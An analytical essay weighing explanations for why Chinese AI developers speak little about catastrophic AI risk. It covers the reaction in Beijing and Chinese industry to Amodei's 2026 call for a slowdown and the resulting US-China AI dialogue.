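The researchers Kevin Xu met told him that the government should keep AI safe and could do so, which is fairly direct evidence that builders leave catastrophic risk to officials. Lily Kuo of the New York Times explains that confidence in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026). She writes that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. During the pandemic, the government locked down entire cities and tracked millions of residents.

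Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia argues in The News International that this central control may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. Officials can shut down only the machines they can reach, and people all over the world run copies of China's open-weight models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether Beijing had any way to catch a model as capable as Mythos before a lab published it.

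The evidence that builders stay quiet out of fear is weaker. The New York Times article in The Star says only that officials "may" be silencing people who are pessimistic about AI, and its examples are about car crashes and taxi drivers' jobs, not warnings about extinction. Xi has spoken of loss of control, and state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, so the subject is not forbidden. Builders may still be unsure how much they can say.

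A blog post published on 13 September 2026 by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shows what he thought censors would allow. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes it at length. Liu wrote that AI could lead to communism, with much higher living standards, or to something like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, with a few technology companies controlling most resources. He broke off his description of communism because he worried that it would not get past the censors, but he expressed no such worry when describing the frightening future. Five days later the post was still online, and state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically. However, Liu mainly criticized American companies, and a post that accused DeepSeek of endangering humanity might have been received differently.

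If fear is the main reason Chinese builders say little about catastrophe, they should be franker in private, but there is little sign that they are. Moonshot's technicians told foreign visitors off the record that safety research was overrated. H, the anonymous engineer who reads LessWrong, described colleagues who seldom ask what AI fundamentally is, and didn't mention any who worry in private. Liang Wenfeng apparently said nothing about danger in four hours with his investors. None of these settings was ideal for admitting worry, and a confidential survey of Chinese lab staff would be a much better test.

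Lambert's later view that researchers' schooling discouraged debate about society is compatible with both explanations. If builders are quiet because they see the problem as the state's job, we would expect them to say more once the state makes them responsible for part of it. Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which may show whether this happens.

### Customers and the "AI+" plan

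In August 2025 the Chinese government announced "AI+", a plan to add AI to manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. The Star reports that the target is for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi has told the industry to "prioritise practical application". Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi thinks AI can help a huge number of industries. Local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent.

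Competition also discourages companies from talking about catastrophe. Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan fight for the same users, and Chinese companies have given away money and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. A company in such a market gains little by advertising a danger its customers haven't asked about. Safety research also takes computing power away from work that would improve the product.

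But American companies are under commercial pressure too, and it has not kept them quiet. Amodei warned publicly about AI while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Commercial pressure affects what builders say only through what customers, investors and recruits want to hear. A reputation for caution can attract some of these people in America, but there is less evidence that it does in China.

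The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than Chinese AI companies in publishing safety rules and test results, even though it operates under the same censorship and in the same culture, and doesn't lead them in capability. It relies more on public funding than on customers, which makes commercial pressure a good explanation for why the companies publish less. But the lab's leaders may also do safety work because the government wants a role in international talks.

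DeepSeek is the main counterexample to the idea that Chinese builders say little about catastrophe because they need to please customers or investors. Liang's hedge fund supported the company for three years before he took outside money, so he had less need to please either group than his rivals did, but he still didn't talk about danger.

### Rising living standards and old philosophies

Afra Wang, whose interview with H appeared in 2025, explains Chinese optimism through her own family. Her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Today her grandmother shops on a Xiaomi phone, and delivery drones fly over her flat. In a passage The Star quotes, Wang writes that AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward" to people with such memories.

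Seeing technology improve people's lives may make builders expect more from AI without making them think it is safe. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers who had studied in Asia thought extremely good outcomes more likely than those who had studied in North America did, but thought extremely bad outcomes no less likely.

Other writers explain the difference by older cultural traditions. The summary of Kuo's article attributes it partly to a Chinese view of AI as part of nature, in contrast to Western visions of apocalypse. Such explanations are hard to test because a long tradition contains ideas that fit almost any attitude. If Chinese builders were terrified of AI, a writer could cite the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic in which a gardener refuses a device for drawing water because he thinks machines give their users machine-like hearts.

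China also has stories about the end of the world. For centuries, White Lotus sects taught that the age would end in disaster before a new Buddha came. China's most famous science-fiction novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, is about an alien invasion that threatens to wipe out humanity.

A shared philosophy also can't explain why people who share it disagree. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi know Chinese tradition as well as anyone at Moonshot, and they warn of extinction. Arthur Mensch of Mistral comes from a country with a Christian tradition of apocalypse, yet he dismisses AGI. And an ancient outlook can't explain recent changes, such as the much longer discussion of loss of control in China's 2026 safety framework.

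The philosophical claims would have more support if builders who grew up in China remained unconcerned after years in American labs, because their upbringing would then be a more likely cause than their workplace. The AI Impacts surveys are weak evidence against this. Many of the respondents who studied in Asia had moved abroad, and as a group they were not less worried. But people who move may differ from those who stay, and the Asian group includes people from several countries besides China.

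### Funders and communities

Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk traces the earnestness of American talk about AI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. American donors were funding research on AI risk years before chatbots were useful. Students in California who worried about AI could find a forum to discuss it, then a grant, and eventually a job. Concordia AI and a few institutes work on AI risk in China, but students in Beijing have had fewer of these opportunities.

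The Star notes that China also does not permit independent trade unions, which are among the most vocal critics of AI in the West. Unions are more likely to warn about unemployment than extinction, so their absence better explains why Chinese builders hear little about job losses than why they say little about catastrophe.

Unlike distance from the frontier, the lack of institutions in China can help explain why some Americans worried about dangerous AI when it was still remote and Chinese builders said little. But institutions can result from interest in a subject as well as cause it, and researchers have not separated the two. The French builder Mensch does not fit this explanation easily either, because he had Oxford's institute and a European debate about AI nearby and was not persuaded. The explanation would also look weak if Chinese safety institutes grew for several years and company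 builders still said as little about catastrophe as they do now.

### The call to slow down and Beijing's answer

Chinese builders had reasons to distrust Anthropic before Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026. A year earlier, the company had barred Chinese-controlled firms from using its models. Amodei had also compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*.

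In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that Chinese commentators called this "the thief crying thief", saying Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data it took without permission. In May Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, complained that the company could have advocated dialogue instead.

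Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Along with a slower pace, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese firms from using foreign data centres remotely. He thought these and other measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

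Beijing answered within two days. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" on Sunday. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay the same day, accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. He was most concerned that deepfakes and influence operations could disrupt social stability, and his next concern was cyberattacks. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction.

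A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Many reports took his answer as a rejection of the call to slow down, but Guo could object to Amodei's claim and still agree that AI might escape human control.

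The commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei wanted to restrict China now and cooperate with it later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Other Chinese media described the American warnings as "fear marketing".

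State media also made a commercial argument. The Global Times noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the paper that compulsory audits and stricter tests would hurt small companies more than the leading companies, which can afford them. He may be right about the cost, but the tests could still be necessary if the danger is real.

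The request for chip controls doesn't reveal Amodei's motive either. Someone who sincerely feared AI and doubted that China would slow down might ask for them, and so would someone who only wanted to beat Chinese competitors. A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it accepts harm to its own business. In later essays, Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

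Some Chinese officials and state media rejected Amodei but agreed with parts of his warning. China Daily said the American companies wanted to slow China's advance, but it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The new safety framework, which discusses loss of control at length, came out within days of Amodei's essay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, said Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

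### What the builders themselves said

Builders complained mostly about fairness. Zhang Xuanming of Alibaba's Qwen team wrote on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that people who already had resources could withstand a pause but people still building their careers could not. He argued that a slowdown was a precaution for the market leaders but threatened to close the frontier to rising companies before they could compete. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo* (2026) quotes him and two others. Lin Junyang, who used to lead the Qwen models, asked why Americans were telling him to slow down just as he was trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why they always got to set the rules and then change them.

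In these remarks, the three objected to who was asking for a slowdown and who would be put at a disadvantage by it. None of them disputed that AI could be catastrophic. Amodei's plan would call for Chinese companies to slow down while they were in second place and the chip controls were making it harder to catch up, so they had reason to object even if they shared his fears.

Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek writes kernels, the small programs that make a model's calculations run efficiently on a chip. He expected AI to match his work within six months to a year, after which he expected to keep his job only by directing AI agents. He thought that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote.

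Liu thinks very capable AI is close and that the race towards it is destructive, but he is mainly afraid that a few companies will control it. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because cheap, open models might make such concentrated control a little less likely.

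Like Amodei, he thinks the race is dangerous, fears what happens if the other side wins, and works at a lab that he believes will make the outcome better, but neither man can reassure the other by explaining his good intentions.

Irene Zhang found that comments on Liu's post and on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. Some called Amodei's warnings alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She thinks Chinese technologists once felt they shared the same hopes as their American counterparts and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she had told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei believes democracies must stay ahead in AI. The acquaintance found the idea almost too simple to be true and asked if there was anything else behind it.

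Four people on social media are a small sample, and those who post may be angrier than their colleagues. NDTV Profit also mentions a DeepSeek engineer, very probably Liu again, who rejected the slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep AI open and affordable. The companies' conduct is consistent with these views, though, since Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month despite the appeal for a slowdown.

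Distrust explains the anger of September well but the earlier quiet less well. H was already complaining in 2025 about his colleagues' lack of interest in deeper questions. If distrust of Americans were the main obstacle, we would expect builders to respond more readily to Chinese scientists who give the same warning. Andrew Yao has given it in Shanghai, but few company builders have publicly joined him.

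### Talks between the governments

While this argument was going on, the two governments held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

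In a speech in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Builders do most of this testing, so the exchange would bring the US-China dialogue close to their work.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*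 (2026). Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Chinese builder who expects the slowdown to apply mainly to China could find support in that speech, because Trump was rejecting the global limits that Amodei wanted China to accept.

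By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami that month.

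Kanchwala also describes a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese experts rejected new American appeals to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who had earlier prioritized delivering AI to everyone over AGI, wanted to require companies to report incidents, and suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as an AI accident. Xue Lan of Tsinghua warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

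Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's proposal, because a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them beforehand. Amodei's latest proposal, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, avoids this difficulty but would also slow harmless systems. This disagreement is narrower than the one in September, when Chinese critics mostly argued about American motives.

### Telling the explanations apart

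Several of these explanations share causes. A shortage of chips keeps Chinese models behind the frontier and leaves companies less computing power for safety research. Being behind also creates distrust, because a pause would do the most harm to companies that are trying to catch up. Political control makes it hard to start independent organisations and encourages builders to leave large questions to the state.

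They differ in what should make builders speak up:

| If the main cause is | Builders should say more about catastrophe when |
|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Their own models become more dangerous |
| Fear of speaking | They can talk in private or officials encourage them |
| Leaving it to the state | The state makes them responsible for the problem |
| Commercial pressure | Customers or regulators reward caution |
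| Culture | Attitudes shift over a generation |
| Lack of institutions | Grants, jobs and forums appear |
| Distrust of Americans | Chinese scientists give the warning |

The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations: many Chinese builders are behind the frontier, and they leave the problem to the state. Builders have given both reasons to visitors or reporters, and Z.ai became more cautious about releasing weights as its models got better at hacking. Commercial pressure helps explain why companies do less safety work than the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Distrust made builders hostile to the call for a slowdown, but many of them said little about catastrophe even before that call.

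China's lack of institutions deserves more attention than it gets, because institutions are the best available explanation for why Americans started worrying so early. Fear of the censors probably also helps keep Chinese builders quiet, though nobody has measured how much. The claims about ancient philosophy have the least support.
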